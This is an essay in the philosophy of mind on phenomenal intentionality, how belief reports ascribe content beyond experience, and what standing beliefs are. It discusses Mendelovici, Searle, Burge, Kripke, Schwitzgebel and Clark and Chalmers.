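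Mendelovici and Bourget give a more exact version of the argument, aimed at functionalists who explain content entirely by how the causal links between inner states match the logical links between claims. The trouble is that very different meanings can have the same logical links. Suppose an inner language has two names, "a" and "b", and a word "F" that means "is getting wet". Ana is indoors and Ben is out in the rain. Now swap the two people wherever they come into the interpretation:

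| | Ordinary interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "a" stands for | Ana | Ben |
| "b" stands for | Ben | Ana |
| "F" is true of | Ben | Ana |
| "b is F" | true | true |
| "a is F" | false | false |

The swap doesn't change which sentences are true. Suppose also that it applies only to the actual situation, and that the symbols keep their ordinary interpretation in every other possible situation. Then each sentence is true in exactly the same situations as before. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible situation in which the first is true, so the entailments are the same too. The links between the inner sentences therefore can't determine whether "b" stands for Ben or for Ana. With more people and objects to swap, the interpretations could differ enormously.

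A functionalist can appeal to the outside world and say that "b" stands for Ben because Ben causes the person to use it. Mendelovici and Bourget reply that this brings back the problem about colour. Lewis's solution was to prefer interpretations that pick out natural groups of things, which would rule out an "F" that means one thing here and another everywhere else. Mendelovici and Bourget answer that it is unclear why naturalness should affect what a thought is about. That's a fair question, but defenders of phenomenal intentionality face a similar one about why experience should affect what a thought is about.

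Interpretationists accept that there is sometimes no fact about which of two interpretations is right, even if Ella insists that she knew what she thought. Pitt gives her some support by arguing that people can tell what they are thinking without working it out, and that they could do this only if each thought had its own phenomenal character. Joseph Levine replies that people might simply form accurate thoughts about their thoughts, with no special feel to guide them.

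The argument from determinacy also implies, less obviously, that experience isn't physical. If content is determinate but all the physical facts together leave it open, then whatever settles it isn't physical, and the argument's defenders hold that experience settles it. Adam Pautz, who accepts a version of phenomenal intentionality, objects to the argument partly for this reason. A physicalist can answer that some combination of physical facts must settle what people are thinking about, even though no one has yet said which.

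### Searle's connection principle

Searle tried to show that even unconscious states depend on consciousness for their content. He pointed out that people always think of a thing in some particular way. Lois Lane can want to marry Superman without wanting to marry Clark Kent, although they are the same man. Searle called the way a state represents something its aspectual shape. Ludwig (1993), in *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle*, sets out the argument roughly like this:

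1. All states with content have an aspectual shape.
2. Facts about neurons or behaviour can't by themselves amount to an aspectual shape.
3. While a state is unconscious, there is nothing to it except facts about neurons.
4. Unconscious states such as beliefs do have aspectual shapes, so they must get them from some relation to other states.
5. The only relation that could provide one is that the state could become a conscious thought or experience.

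Searle concluded that an unconscious state is mental only if it could in principle become conscious, which he called the connection principle. Ana's belief that umbrellas keep off rain meets this condition because she could bring it to mind at any time. Linguists say people also follow rules of grammar that they can't notice. Since these rules fail the condition, Searle held that they aren't mental states and that there is really only a brain that produces grammatical speech.

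Ludwig accepts the connection principle but thinks the argument for it fails. Searle also held that what happens in the brain is always enough to cause whatever mental states a person has. So if neurons can give conscious thoughts an aspectual shape, he needs a reason why they can't do the same for unconscious ones. He can't say that neurons never give thoughts an aspectual shape, because then conscious thoughts wouldn't have one either. And if he says that neurons can't do it while the state is unconscious, he assumes what he was trying to prove. Believers in a language of thought would also reject the second step, since Lois might have one inner word for Superman and another for Clark Kent.

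It's also unclear what "could become conscious" means. Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, imagine a pill that makes people aware of the grammatical rules they follow. If the mere possibility of such a pill is enough, the rules are mental after all, and Searle's requirement poses no problem for linguists. Searle needs to say that the very same state could have been conscious. Fodor and Lepore find that implausible because becoming conscious can change what a state does. When a word is on the tip of your tongue, something in your mind leads you to guess words with the same first letter and the same number of syllables. Once the word comes to you, you just say it, so the state that made you guess may not be the same one that lets you say the word.

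Fodor and Lepore admit that this is a technical objection, and a better statement of the principle might avoid it. Block, in *Consciousness and accessibility*, doubts that many cognitive scientists care whether the rules count as mental. Their explanations work as long as something in the brain does what the rules are supposed to do.

### Beliefs that nobody is thinking

Most beliefs that people attribute to one another are standing beliefs, like Ana's belief about umbrellas, and people don't consciously experience them while thinking of something else. In *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality*, a review of Mendelovici's book, Stratman (2021) gives the example of his belief that he has to collect his daughter from school at three. It guides what he does all day, but he thinks about it only now and then. If all content were phenomenal content, the belief would be about collecting her only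 while he was thinking about it.

Defenders of phenomenal intentionality have three ways to deal with a state that seems to have content but no phenomenal character:

- They can deny that the state has any content. Strawson, Pitt and Mendelovici say this about standing beliefs. Philosophers often call this response eliminativism, but it doesn't imply that there are no beliefs.
- They can say that the state has more phenomenal character than people notice, a response known as inflationism. Pitt and Bourget think this may be true of some unconscious processes in the brain, but apparently nobody says it about standing beliefs.
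- They can say that the state derives its content from conscious states, which is called derivativism. Searle, Kriegel and Bourget take this view of standing beliefs, though they disagree about how the derivation works.

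## Whether experience can supply the content that belief reports ascribe

Even a thought someone is having right now can be a problem for defenders of phenomenal intentionality, because a report of the thought often says more than seems to be going through the person's mind. Suppose Ana is at a talk on dualism, the view that minds are not physical, and thinks that the mental supervenes on the physical. *Must Psychology Be Individualistic* defines supervenience roughly as a relation in which one thing can't differ unless another does. For example, the picture on a screen supervenes on the pixels, because two pictures can't differ unless some pixel does. Ana thinks that minds depend on physical facts in this way.

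Mendelovici suggests that very little may be present in the mind of someone who has a thought about supervenience, perhaps just the word "supervenes", an image of one thing above another, and a vague sense of dependence. Ben, who is sitting next to Ana, attributes much more to her. He assumes that she understands what supervenience is when he predicts what she will ask the speaker, and if she contradicts the definition, he will think she has made a mistake. Pitt and others would deny that her experience contains so little, but anyone who has used a technical term in a hurry will probably recognise Mendelovici's description.

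### What reports add

Mendelovici calls whatever a person is directly aware of in having a thought its immediate content. She identifies three ways in which belief reports go beyond it:

- They ascribe rich descriptive content, such as a full understanding of supervenience.
- They ascribe content that includes particular objects. If Ben says that Ana believes George is a bachelor, then George himself, the flesh-and-blood man, is supposed to be part of what she believes. But introspection doesn't seem to reveal George, only ideas or images of him.
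- They ascribe broad content, which depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. If experience depends only on what is going on inside a person, it can't account for a difference in content between two inner duplicates.

The usual example of broad content is Twin Earth, from Putnam's *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975). This imaginary planet is like Earth except that its lakes contain a liquid other than H₂O, with a long chemical formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ. The liquid tastes like water and quenches thirst, and people there call it "water". In 1750 nobody on either planet knew the chemistry, so Oscar on Earth and his counterpart on Twin Earth could have had the same feelings and inner monologue. Yet Oscar's word "water" was true of H₂O and his counterpart's of XYZ. If someone had handed Oscar a glass of XYZ, he would have called it water and been wrong, because he used the word for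 whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the lakes around him.

Human bodies are largely water, so Oscar's counterpart couldn't be an exact copy of him, but Putnam has other examples that avoid this problem. He admits that he can't tell an elm from a beech, and that his ideas of the two trees are exactly the same. His word "elm" is still true only of elms, as it is when anyone else uses it, so he concludes that "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

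These examples are about what words apply to, but Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, made a similar argument about thoughts. A man has had arthritis for years and has many ordinary beliefs about it, such as that it hurts more in his wrists than his ankles. One day he tells his doctor that he is afraid it has spread to his thigh. The doctor says this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

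Burge then asks us to imagine that the man's life goes the same way physically, from his birth until he speaks to the doctor, but in a community where people also use "arthritis" for various ailments outside the joints. His pains, his mental images and the words he says to himself are the same too. In this community the word doesn't mean arthritis, and the man has had no other way to pick up the idea. Burge concludes that he has no beliefs about arthritis. This directly challenges the idea that experience determines all content, since the man's experience is the same in both cases and only other people's use of the word differs.

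*Foundations of Mind*, a review of Burge's essays, says that Putnam was misleading about where meanings are. It reads Burge as holding that meanings are in the head, but that which meanings they are depends partly on what is outside it. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, says that Burge's argument doesn't come close to showing what both supporters and opponents of broad content have taken it to show. When corrected, the man in Burge's example gives up his opinion rather than protesting that he was using the word in his own way. This counts against a sceptic who might say that the man has his own idea of arthritis, one that covers thighs, and that what he told the doctor was true.

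The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some defenders of phenomenal intentionality, including Siewert and Farkas, deny that there is any broad content to explain. On their view, both Oscars think the same thing, and their surroundings determine only which liquid makes it true. Similarly, "I'm hungry" arguably means the same thing whoever says it, but Ana's hunger makes it true when she says it, and Ben's does when he says it. This view implies that when we report that Oscar has beliefs about water and his counterpart doesn't, we aren't describing a difference in what they think.

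### Pierre's two beliefs about London

Kripke (1979), in *A Puzzle about Belief*, described a man whose beliefs are hard to report. Pierre grows up in France speaking only French. He hears how lovely London is and accepts the sentence "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an ugly part of London and learns English from his neighbours, without a dictionary. He now accepts "London is not pretty", but he still accepts the French sentence because he has never realised that "Londres" and "London" name the same city.

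People ordinarily assume that someone who understands a sentence and sincerely accepts it believes what it says, and that translating the sentence doesn't change this. On these assumptions, Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that London is not pretty. But he only lacks a piece of information. He hasn't made a mistake in logic, and he could not discover the problem by thinking harder.

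Loar concluded from cases like these that the content that explains what people do depends on how they themselves take things to be, and that the "that" clause of a report need not capture it. Burge's patient would say and do the same things in either community until his doctor answers, although the correct reports of his beliefs differ. Pierre has two different conceptions of London. One might make him long to visit and the other might make him want to leave, but both reports use the same name, "London".

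If Loar is right, we can explain behaviour without finding George or H₂O in anyone's experience. Broad content still exists on his view, but it comes from the thinker's society and surroundings. His view helps much less with supervenience. Ana can explain what the word means, while the person behind her has only heard it before. This difference doesn't depend on how other people talk, and it affects which of them will ask a good question. Loar himself held that a thought gets much of its content from its connections to other thoughts, and ultimately from experience.

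### Giving content to one's own thoughts

Mendelovici thinks the missing content comes from the thinker. Mendelovici argues as follows:

1. Ascribing a content to something is enough to make it represent that content, in a derived way, for whoever does the ascribing.
2. People at least sometimes ascribe contents to their own immediate contents, to their inner states or to themselves.
3. So these things at least sometimes represent further contents in a derived way.

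Everyday cases, like the salt shaker that stood for a getaway car, support the first premise. A stop sign on an empty road still means "stop", so nobody has to be thinking about the meaning at the time. For the second premise, Mendelovici introduces "cashing out thoughts", which spell out what the thinker means by something. If Ana asked herself what she meant by "supervenes", she might think, "By this I mean that there can be no difference in the one without a difference in the other." According to Mendelovici, Ana doesn't have to think this during the talk, as long as she *would* think it after sufficient reflection. Her vague sense of dependence then stands for the whole definition, much as an abbreviation stands for a phrase.

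That is a direct ascription, because the cashing out thought contains the content it ascribes. An indirect ascription picks out a content without containing it. A child might mean by "plus" whatever mathematicians mean by it, and so ascribe a content that she couldn't state herself. Mendelovici also uses indirect ascription to include objects in what people think. Someone who would say "by 'Eleni' I mean my first child" ascribes Eleni herself to the thought. If Oscar would say that by "water" he means the clear, drinkable liquid in the rivers around here, his thought represents H₂O, and his counterpart's represents XYZ. Burge's patient fits this account well, because he defers to his doctor at once, which suggests that all along he meant by "arthritis" whatever doctors mean by it.

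Mendelovici also has a stranger example of broad content. Suppose two duplicates in 2020 would each look up "water" online before saying what they meant by it. They would find different formulas and so have different cashing out thoughts. What they mean would therefore depend on their surroundings, even though the ascription is direct. This example makes the account look rather permissive, because most people would say that someone who looks up the formula for water has learned something about water, not that she had already been thinking it.

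Mendelovici accepts that "sufficient reflection" is vague, and that what people think can therefore be indeterminate. You might say on one occasion that by "bachelor" you mean an unmarried man, and on another that you mean a man available for marriage. There may be no fact about whether your thought that George is a bachelor puts him in a class that includes the Pope. That seems right, since few people have considered the question.

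To turn this into a theory of belief, Mendelovici adds that the attitude is itself part of what a person represents. Believing that it is raining is, roughly, representing it as a fact that it is raining. Mendelovici calls beliefs "self-verifying fictions" because people make them up, as they do stories, but making them up is enough for them to exist. Similarly, if a dog's owners decide that it is called Rex, then it is called Rex, although there was no prior fact about its name for them to discover. For a fictionalist like Toon, talk of what Ana believes is a useful metaphor, but for Mendelovici it is literally true if Ana would acknowledge the belief.

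The cashing out thoughts need content too, and it would be circular to say that they get it from further cashing out thoughts. Mendelovici therefore says that their immediate contents do the cashing out. So Ana must be able to have the parts of the definition consciously in mind, if only one at a time. One part is the claim that there *can* be no difference of a certain kind. It is hard to say what representing possibility is like, as opposed to hearing oneself say "can". If that experience is as thin as her experience of supervenience, the original problem comes back. The account needs some thoughts whose full content is present in experience, and critics of cognitive phenomenology will doubt that any thoughts about such abstract subjects are like that.

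### Other sources of the missing content

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kriegel holds that a state without phenomenal content of its own has a derived content if an ideal interpreter would ascribe that content to it. The interpreter is perfectly rational and knows every fact about the world except the facts about derived content. The interpreter would know what Ana has read, what conclusions she draws and how she would answer any question about supervenience, and would presumably ascribe the definition on that basis. This view resembles Dennett's interpretationism, except that the content ultimately comes from the interpreter's conscious experience.

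Mendelovici objects that ascribing a content to something gives it that content only for the person who ascribes it. If she decides that her pen stands for the person with the longest hair on Earth, it does so for her and for anyone who goes along with her, but not for cats or for the pen. An ideal interpreter's ascriptions would therefore give Ana's state a content for the interpreter and not for Ana. Kriegel could reply that we can learn little about minds from pens. But he has another difficulty. His interpreter only has to be possible, so Ana's thought might derive its content from an experience that nobody has ever had.

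Adam Pautz argues that sensory experience helps to determine what it is rational for a person to believe, which in turn helps to determine what they do believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his theory holds that a person's sensory experiences and the causal roles of those experiences fix what it is rational for that person to believe. This fixes the narrow content of the person's beliefs, and causal links to the environment then fix the broad content. The theory doesn't require thoughts to have any special phenomenal character. Ana has heard lectures on supervenience and read definitions of it, so the most reasonable overall set of beliefs for someone with her experiences would presumably include one about supervenience as philosophers define it.

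It is difficult for Pautz to explain how the sounds of a lecture could make it rational for Ana to believe something so abstract without relying on what she already understands. Irrational beliefs are also a difficulty for him, though like Lewis, he can say that the best overall interpretation of a person may include some. Mendelovici's account allows for them more easily, because people can ascribe foolish beliefs to themselves. Both accounts can handle Pierre, because it is reasonable for him to think that the city he heard about in France is pretty and that the city he lives in isn't, and he would also put it that way himself.

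David Bourget doesn't think that all derived content comes about in the same way. Mendelovici lists four mechanisms in his account, and each could contribute something to Ana's thought:

- Compositionality means that a thought gets its content from the contents of its parts. Her thought combines ideas of the mental, the physical and supervenience.
- Functional connections link a thought to other thoughts. Hers might lead her to conclude that a world physically just like ours would contain the same minds.
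- Descriptive reference picks something out by a description, such as "the relation the lecturer defined last week".
- Deference passes the question to other people, so that she means whatever philosophers mean by the word.

This seems closest to how people use technical terms, since they understand some parts and leave others to experts. But because this involves several mechanisms, Bourget needs a rule for cases where they give different results.

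### Infants, animals and mistakes about oneself

Neither a baby reaching behind a cushion for a toy nor a dog waiting at the door for its owner seems to have thoughts of the form "by this I mean that". Mendelovici can say that they represent whatever their experience presents, which may be a lot. She can also say that they have what she calls trait-beliefs, dispositions to act as if something were true, which need not represent anything. She agrees with Baker that people's ability to think of themselves as themselves is important, and Baker held that only self-conscious creatures have this ability.

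But people explain the dog's behaviour in the same way as Ana's, by saying that it thinks its owner is about to come home and wants to greet him. If the explanation works equally well in both cases, it would be odd for it to refer to a belief in one and only to a disposition in the other. This is less of a problem for Kriegel and Pautz, because an interpreter could make sense of the dog's behaviour, and the dog's experiences might make some expectations more reasonable than others. Bourget can appeal to functional connections, but not to deference to experts, since dogs don't defer to them.

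Another objection is that people can be wrong about what they think. Woodward points out in *Primer, proposal, and paradigm* that, on Mendelovici's view, a sufficiently reflective person can't be wrong about this, because what she would say on reflection determines what she thinks. Woodward argues that there is something for her to be wrong about. In an experiment, people listened to a recording of "the *eel was on the axle", with a sound missing at the asterisk, and heard "wheel". When the sentence ended with "orange", they heard "peel". Their knowledge of axles and oranges seems to have influenced what they heard before they could have ascribed any thought to themselves. Similarly, people who get a joke laugh at once, without first going through the facts that make it funny.

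Woodward also imagines recognising a friend called Susanna in the street and smiling and waving at her. Someone who did this and then sincerely said that she had recognised Krista would be mistaken about her own thought. Mendelovici could reply that more reflection would correct this mistake. She could also say that the states that fill in missing sounds belong to the brain's processing and don't really represent anything. The first reply is reasonable, but if reflection brings the woman's description into line with a memory of Susanna that was already guiding her, the memory seems to have had the content before she reflected.

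Woodward proposes that conscious thinking programs the brain. On this view, when Ana first worked through the definition of supervenience, she formed a neural structure that encodes it and leads to the same conclusions as the conscious thought would. The word now activates that structure, which would explain how she can use the definition without reciting it. But the proposal is only a sketch, and Mendelovici would ask why the structure counts as having the content, since Stratman reports her view that one state can't pass its intentionality to another through causal connections alone.

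### Whether derived content does any work

Ben credited Ana with the full definition because he wanted to predict her question. But Mendelovici thinks that fully spelled-out contents probably play little part in how people classify things, draw conclusions or act. People may often put a definition together only when somebody asks for it. She accepts that this gives beliefs a "fairly shallow" psychological reality. An obvious defence is that Ana's disposition to produce the definition is a real fact about her and can help to explain what she asks. A functionalist will answer that the disposition, or whatever underlies it, was then Ana's belief all along, and that ascribing a content to herself added nothing. Kriegel faces a similar challenge, because a merely possible interpreter can't cause Ana to raise her hand.

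We can compare the accounts by considering a thinker about whom they disagree. Suppose that Ana, when asked what she means by supervenience of the mental on the physical, always says that two people with identical bodies would have identical thoughts. Yet she accepts Burge's description of the arthritis patient, whose thoughts differ between the two communities although his body is the same. Her reasoning fits a weaker claim, that minds cannot differ without a physical difference *somewhere*, perhaps outside the body. If she would stand by her definition however long she reflected, Mendelovici's account implies that she means the stronger claim. Kriegel's interpreter might well ascribe the weaker one, because it makes better sense of everything else she says. Pautz would ask which claim her experiences make it more reasonable for her to believe. On Bourget's account, deference might point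 to one claim and functional connections to the other.

Psychologists could look for people like this by asking people to reflect on what they mean by a word, then testing whether their answers predict the conclusions they draw and the examples they recognise. If the answers nearly always did, the choice between the accounts would hardly matter for predicting what people do. If they often didn't, Mendelovici could still say that the answers give the person's beliefs and that something else guides what they do. Part of her reason is that people would otherwise be open to praise or blame for beliefs they don't recognise as their own. Stratman worries that such disputes about which states count as really having content may be merely verbal. But Ben would have a practical reason to disagree with Mendelovici. If the speaker brought up the arthritis patient, Ben would expect Ana to nod, and he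 could explain why by saying that she doesn't believe quite what she says she does.

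## What a belief is when nobody is thinking it

People would say that Ana believes Paris is in France even while she is asleep, but she can't check this by introspection, because whenever she looks for the belief, she consciously thinks that Paris is in France. Mendelovici compares this to a refrigerator light, which is on whenever anyone opens the door. Someone who knew nothing about refrigerators might conclude that the light is always on. Similarly, finding a belief whenever we look for it doesn't show that it is there the rest of the time.

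We could settle the question about the light by leaving a camera in the refrigerator. It's harder to say what would settle the question about Ana. Something about her must last through the night, because she will say "France" tomorrow if anyone asks, and a person who has never heard of Paris won't. Philosophers disagree about what this is, and about whether it has anything to do with Paris before she wakes up. They describe the sleeping Ana in different ways:

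- Representationalists such as Fodor say that her memory contains a representation with the content that Paris is in France, ready for use when she needs it.
- Eric Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, says that she has a bundle of dispositions to act, think and feel as people who believe this typically do. For example, she would look for Paris on a map of France and would be surprised to find it in Belgium.
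- Declan Smithies, in *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction*, says that she is disposed to feel convinced that Paris is in France.
- Strawson and Pitt say that she is disposed to think consciously that Paris is in France, but that this disposition has no content of its own.
- Searle and Bourget say that her state does have this content, which it derives from the conscious thoughts it can lead to. Mendelovici says that Ana ascribes the content to herself, because she would accept it as her own if it came to mind.

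### Dispositions old and new

A disposition can be present while nothing is happening. Salt in a dry cupboard is soluble, and a sleeping athlete may be someone who runs a mile in six minutes. This makes dispositions an attractive way to explain how people can have beliefs while they sleep.

Older dispositionalists, such as Ruth Barcan Marcus, concentrated on outward behaviour. On their view, someone who believes that Paris is in France tends to agree when others say so, and generally acts as if it were true. But what people do also depends on what they want, and some beliefs hardly affect behaviour at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet, and an American who never travels and believes that there is at least one church in Nice. A dispositionalist can say that the Muscovite would speak up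 if the political climate changed, but it is hard to list all such conditions.

Schwitzgebel's version includes dispositions to have experiences and to draw conclusions. The Muscovite feels disapproval when he reads the newspaper, and says things to himself that he wouldn't say aloud. Schwitzgebel compares believing something to having a personality trait. People can fit the profile of a believer more or less closely, just as they can be more or less extraverted. He doesn't try to define belief without mentioning other mental states, so he avoids the behaviourists' problem of circularity, but his account therefore does little to show how a purely physical creature could have beliefs.

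In an essay for a collection on belief edited by Schwitzgebel and Jonathan Jong, Smithies argues that feeling convinced is enough for believing, however the person behaves. He imagines Karl, who feels convinced that an impostor has replaced his spouse. Karl has hardly any evidence for this, and the feeling doesn't make him anxious or lead him to call the police. According to Smithies, Karl is irrational because his conviction breaks the rules of rationality that apply to beliefs. Since only beliefs are subject to those rules, he concludes that the conviction is a belief, even though it does almost nothing that beliefs usually do.

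Malmgren, in *Beliefs as Dispositions to Make Judgments*, criticises an earlier version of this view. Malmgren finds it very implausible that someone could believe something and have no tendency at all to reconsider it in light of evidence, unless something interferes. In real patients with delusions like Karl's, an illness probably does interfere. Malmgren prefers a hybrid view, on which a believer must have a few essential dispositions and enough of the others.

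Smithies is right that we can criticise Karl's conviction while he feels it. It is less clear that the argument works for the disposition Karl has while asleep. We can criticise someone for having a quick temper without saying they are angry while asleep.

### Beliefs nobody has considered

Ana has probably never considered whether any elephant is smaller than a pea. If someone asked her, she would say at once that none is, and most people would say she had believed this all along. If every belief is a stored representation, her memory must contain this belief, another about elephants and lentils, and so on without end.

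Representationalists usually say that a person stores only some of their beliefs, which are called explicit. The rest are implicit, because the person could quickly work them out from what is stored. Quickness is a matter of degree, so there is no sharp line between what a person implicitly believes and what they could merely work out. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum count only stored representations as literally believed. They think experiments can identify stored beliefs, because working something out takes time. People who have stored the belief that there are eight planets should confirm it faster than they confirm that there are fewer than 127. Speed alone isn't a perfect test, since it can take longer to remember an old password than to work out whether there are more atoms in the universe than presidents called Bush.

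In 1994 the philosopher Robert Audi distinguished a dispositional belief, which someone already has while thinking of other things, from a disposition to believe, a readiness to form a belief when the question comes up. Suppose Ana is talking much too loudly on her phone on a train. She would realise this at once if she thought about it, but she doesn't believe it yet, or she would lower her voice. She has only a disposition to believe it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would presumably say the same about the elephants.

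Audi's distinction is a problem for anyone who defines a standing belief by what the person would think on considering the matter, because Ana would feel convinced in both cases. Smithies could require that her conviction come from what she already knows rather than from listening to herself, but then he needs an account of what she already knows. Mendelovici could say that Ana would accept the claim about elephants as something she had always thought, while the claim about her voice would be news to her. Schwitzgebel could say that Ana already has many of the dispositions of someone who believes there are no pea-sized elephants, since one would astonish her, but on the train has few of the dispositions of someone who believes she is being loud. Mendelovici's and Schwitzgebel's replies both fit what people would ordinarily say about the two cases, and neither requires Ana to have facts about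 lentils stored in her memory.

Dennett's example of a chess program is harder for representationalists. The program contains many specific strategies that together make it nearly always bring its queen out early. No line of code specifies this, and nobody could quickly derive it from the code. A person's habits of thought might have a similar effect. Representationalists could deny that such a person believes in bringing the queen out early. If they instead accept that the pattern is enough for belief, they have more or less become dispositionalists.

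### People who say one thing and do another

*The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (Schwitzgebel 2022) describes a man who sincerely says that women and men are equally intelligent and would passionately defend this. Yet he is surprised when a woman says something clever in a meeting, and he needs more evidence to conclude that a woman is clever than to conclude that a man is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christopher Peacocke used a similar case against the view that a standing belief is just a disposition to have certain conscious thoughts. The man's conscious thoughts about equality are what they should be, but it is natural to say he has unconscious sexist beliefs.

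Schwitzgebel thinks the man is in between believing in equality and not believing in it. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2008), he says such people's judgements diverge from their dispositional beliefs. He also warns psychologists that questionnaires about values may record only what people say, not how they live.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would say that the man believes both that women are equally intelligent and that they aren't. On their view, memory consists of fragments that needn't be consistent with one another. One fragment guides what he says and plans, and another guides his quick reactions. They mention Lewis, who once believed that Nassau Street ran north–south, that a certain railway ran east–west, and that the two were parallel. Schwitzgebel objects that saying the man believes both things doesn't help until we add when he acts on each, and by then we have described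 his dispositions. But separate storage might explain things that a list of dispositions doesn't, such as why a good argument can change what the man says without changing his reactions. We would need evidence for the fragments apart from the behaviour they explain to show that this is more than a redescription of that behaviour.

Smithies discusses Schwitzgebel's example of Juliet, a teacher who has read the research and is convinced that all races are equally intelligent. She nevertheless expects less of her black students and gives them lower grades for equal work. Smithies says that Juliet does believe the races are equally intelligent, because she sincerely asserts it, she knows it, and her conviction is a rational response to the evidence. The first reason is open to doubt because it relies on the principle that led to contradictory reports of Pierre's beliefs about London.

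Schwitzgebel worries that crediting people like Juliet with the belief would flatter them. Smithies replies that we can criticise her for failing to live up to the belief only if we credit her with it. He also imagines Julian, who is convinced that his own race is superior but never treats anyone differently. Smithies objects that Schwitzgebel puts Julian and Juliet in the same in-between category, although Juliet's opinion fits the evidence and Julian's doesn't. This objection seems unfair to Schwitzgebel, who can say exactly which dispositions each of them has and never meant "in between" as a full description of either.

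### Tom's keys

Searle and Bourget also have to account for a case in which someone seems to believe one thing but is disposed to judge the opposite. Schiller, in *Phenomenal Dispositions*, describes Tom, who puts his office keys in the cupholder of an exercise bike at the gym. He usually puts them back in his pocket when he finishes, but today he forgets and sets off for his office. If someone asked whether he had them, he would realise he had left them at the gym. Until then, Schiller says, he believes they are in his pocket, although he is disposed to judge that they aren't.

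One reply is that Tom is only acting out of habit. But Schiller points out that Tom also does things that aren't part of his routine. He might decide to use the side door, which needs a key, or plan to have the key copied after he has eaten. Another reply is that Tom really believes his keys are at the gym. But that supposed belief doesn't affect anything he does, while the idea that they are in his pocket explains all of it.

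Schiller stipulates that Tom would judge that his keys are at the gym if the thought occurred to him at all, but in a real case his judgment would probably depend on how the thought came up. A direct question might make him think back to the gym. If he were just choosing a door, he might think "I've got my keys" and feel quite sure of it. A defender of Searle or Bourget would then have to say which way of raising the matter counts. Schwitzgebel doesn't have to choose, because he treats both Tom's choice of door and his answer to a question as evidence of what Tom believes. Schiller accepts that this broader dispositionalism avoids the problem.

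### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers asked whether a belief could be partly outside the believer's head. In their example, Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto (not the Otto in Stich's example) has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere to write down what he learns. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

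They don't think a person believes everything he could look up. Otto's notebook entries count as beliefs because he always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, and trusts it without question. He also accepted the information when he wrote it down, though they are less sure this is necessary. One might object that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook. They answer that we could equally well say Inga believes only that the address is in her memory, and that both descriptions add a pointless step.

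Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who are representationalists, have good grounds for saying that Otto has no belief about the address until he looks, even though a sentence with the right content is stored where he can get at it. They define belief by psychological laws, and notebook entries don't obey those laws. An entry doesn't grow stronger with repetition, and two contradictory entries cause Otto no discomfort until he reads them both. A functionalist who relies on common sense has less reason to deny that Otto has the belief before he looks.

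On Schwitzgebel's account, Otto looks like another in-between case. He will go to 53rd Street if he wants to see the exhibition, but if a friend mentions in passing that the museum is on 51st Street, he won't be surprised until he checks his notebook. Someone who explains standing beliefs by the conscious thoughts they lead to has to decide whether Otto brings a belief to mind or acquires one when he looks in the notebook. The fact that the writing is outside his head doesn't settle this. If Ana's sleeping brain has only derived content, as road signs do, it is hard to see why it should matter so much that Otto's notebook is on his bedside table.

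### Whether anything has to be stored

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's main argument against dispositionalism is that beliefs cause things and dispositions by themselves don't. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it. Likewise, Ana's disposition to say "France" has no effect until something happens in her mind, and they think this event is the activation of a representation. A dispositionalist could say that whatever underlies the disposition does the causing. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that nobody has found a kind of brain state that matches a particular belief. If mental representations underlie the disposition instead, then those representations cause what beliefs are supposed to cause.

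Representationalists also argue that beliefs are true or false, as representations are, and that it is unclear how a disposition could be. Representations would also explain Pierre's case, since he could have two representations of the same city without realising it. A dispositionalist can describe how Pierre reacts to "Londres" and to "London", but representationalists say that this doesn't explain why his reactions differ.

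Schwitzgebel answers that a deep explanation is a virtue only when one is available. He sees no good evidence that believing something usually involves an inner representation with the same content. He compares his opponents to someone who insists that every extravert must have an inner switch set to "E", because otherwise nothing would cause extraverted behaviour. Something inside extraverts does cause it, but it needn't be a switch. He allows that every belief might turn out to have a stored representation, but he wouldn't define belief as having one.

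Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, also asks which representation is supposed to cause a given action. When Ana goes to fetch her umbrella, she might have retrieved the representation that there is an umbrella in the hall, that her umbrella is in the stand by the door, or that something in the hall will keep her dry. She believes all of these and thousands more like them, and it is hard to accept that exactly one of them, or exactly four, caused her to go.

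Gradual forgetting is another of his examples. At college he could easily recall the last name of his roommate's best friend. Later he could only have picked it out from a list, then only unreliably, and eventually not at all. He finds no moment at which the belief disappeared, and doubts that a representation could be half stored. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum have the good reply that a representation can stay in memory while gradually becoming harder to access.

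Their argument about causes shows that something in Ana must produce her answer, but not that she has a separate item for each belief. The connection weights in Ramsey and colleagues' Network A produced all of its answers, and no part of the network stored just one answer. The card-sorting experiment suggests that the form of an instruction matters while people are following it, but that is little evidence of how they store what they aren't thinking about.

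### How much of the dispute is about words

Strawson and Searle agree that Ana, while asleep, is disposed to think consciously that Paris is in France. Strawson concludes that "To have a belief is not to be in any contentful mental state", while Searle says that her state does have content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this disagreement may be partly terminological, and Mendelovici's position supports this. She denies that standing beliefs are intentional states in the strict sense but says that they have derived content, and her essay on belief leaves open whether having derived content is a kind of intentionality. Similarly, people can agree that a record makes no sound in its sleeve but disagree about whether there is music on it, because they use the word "music" differently.

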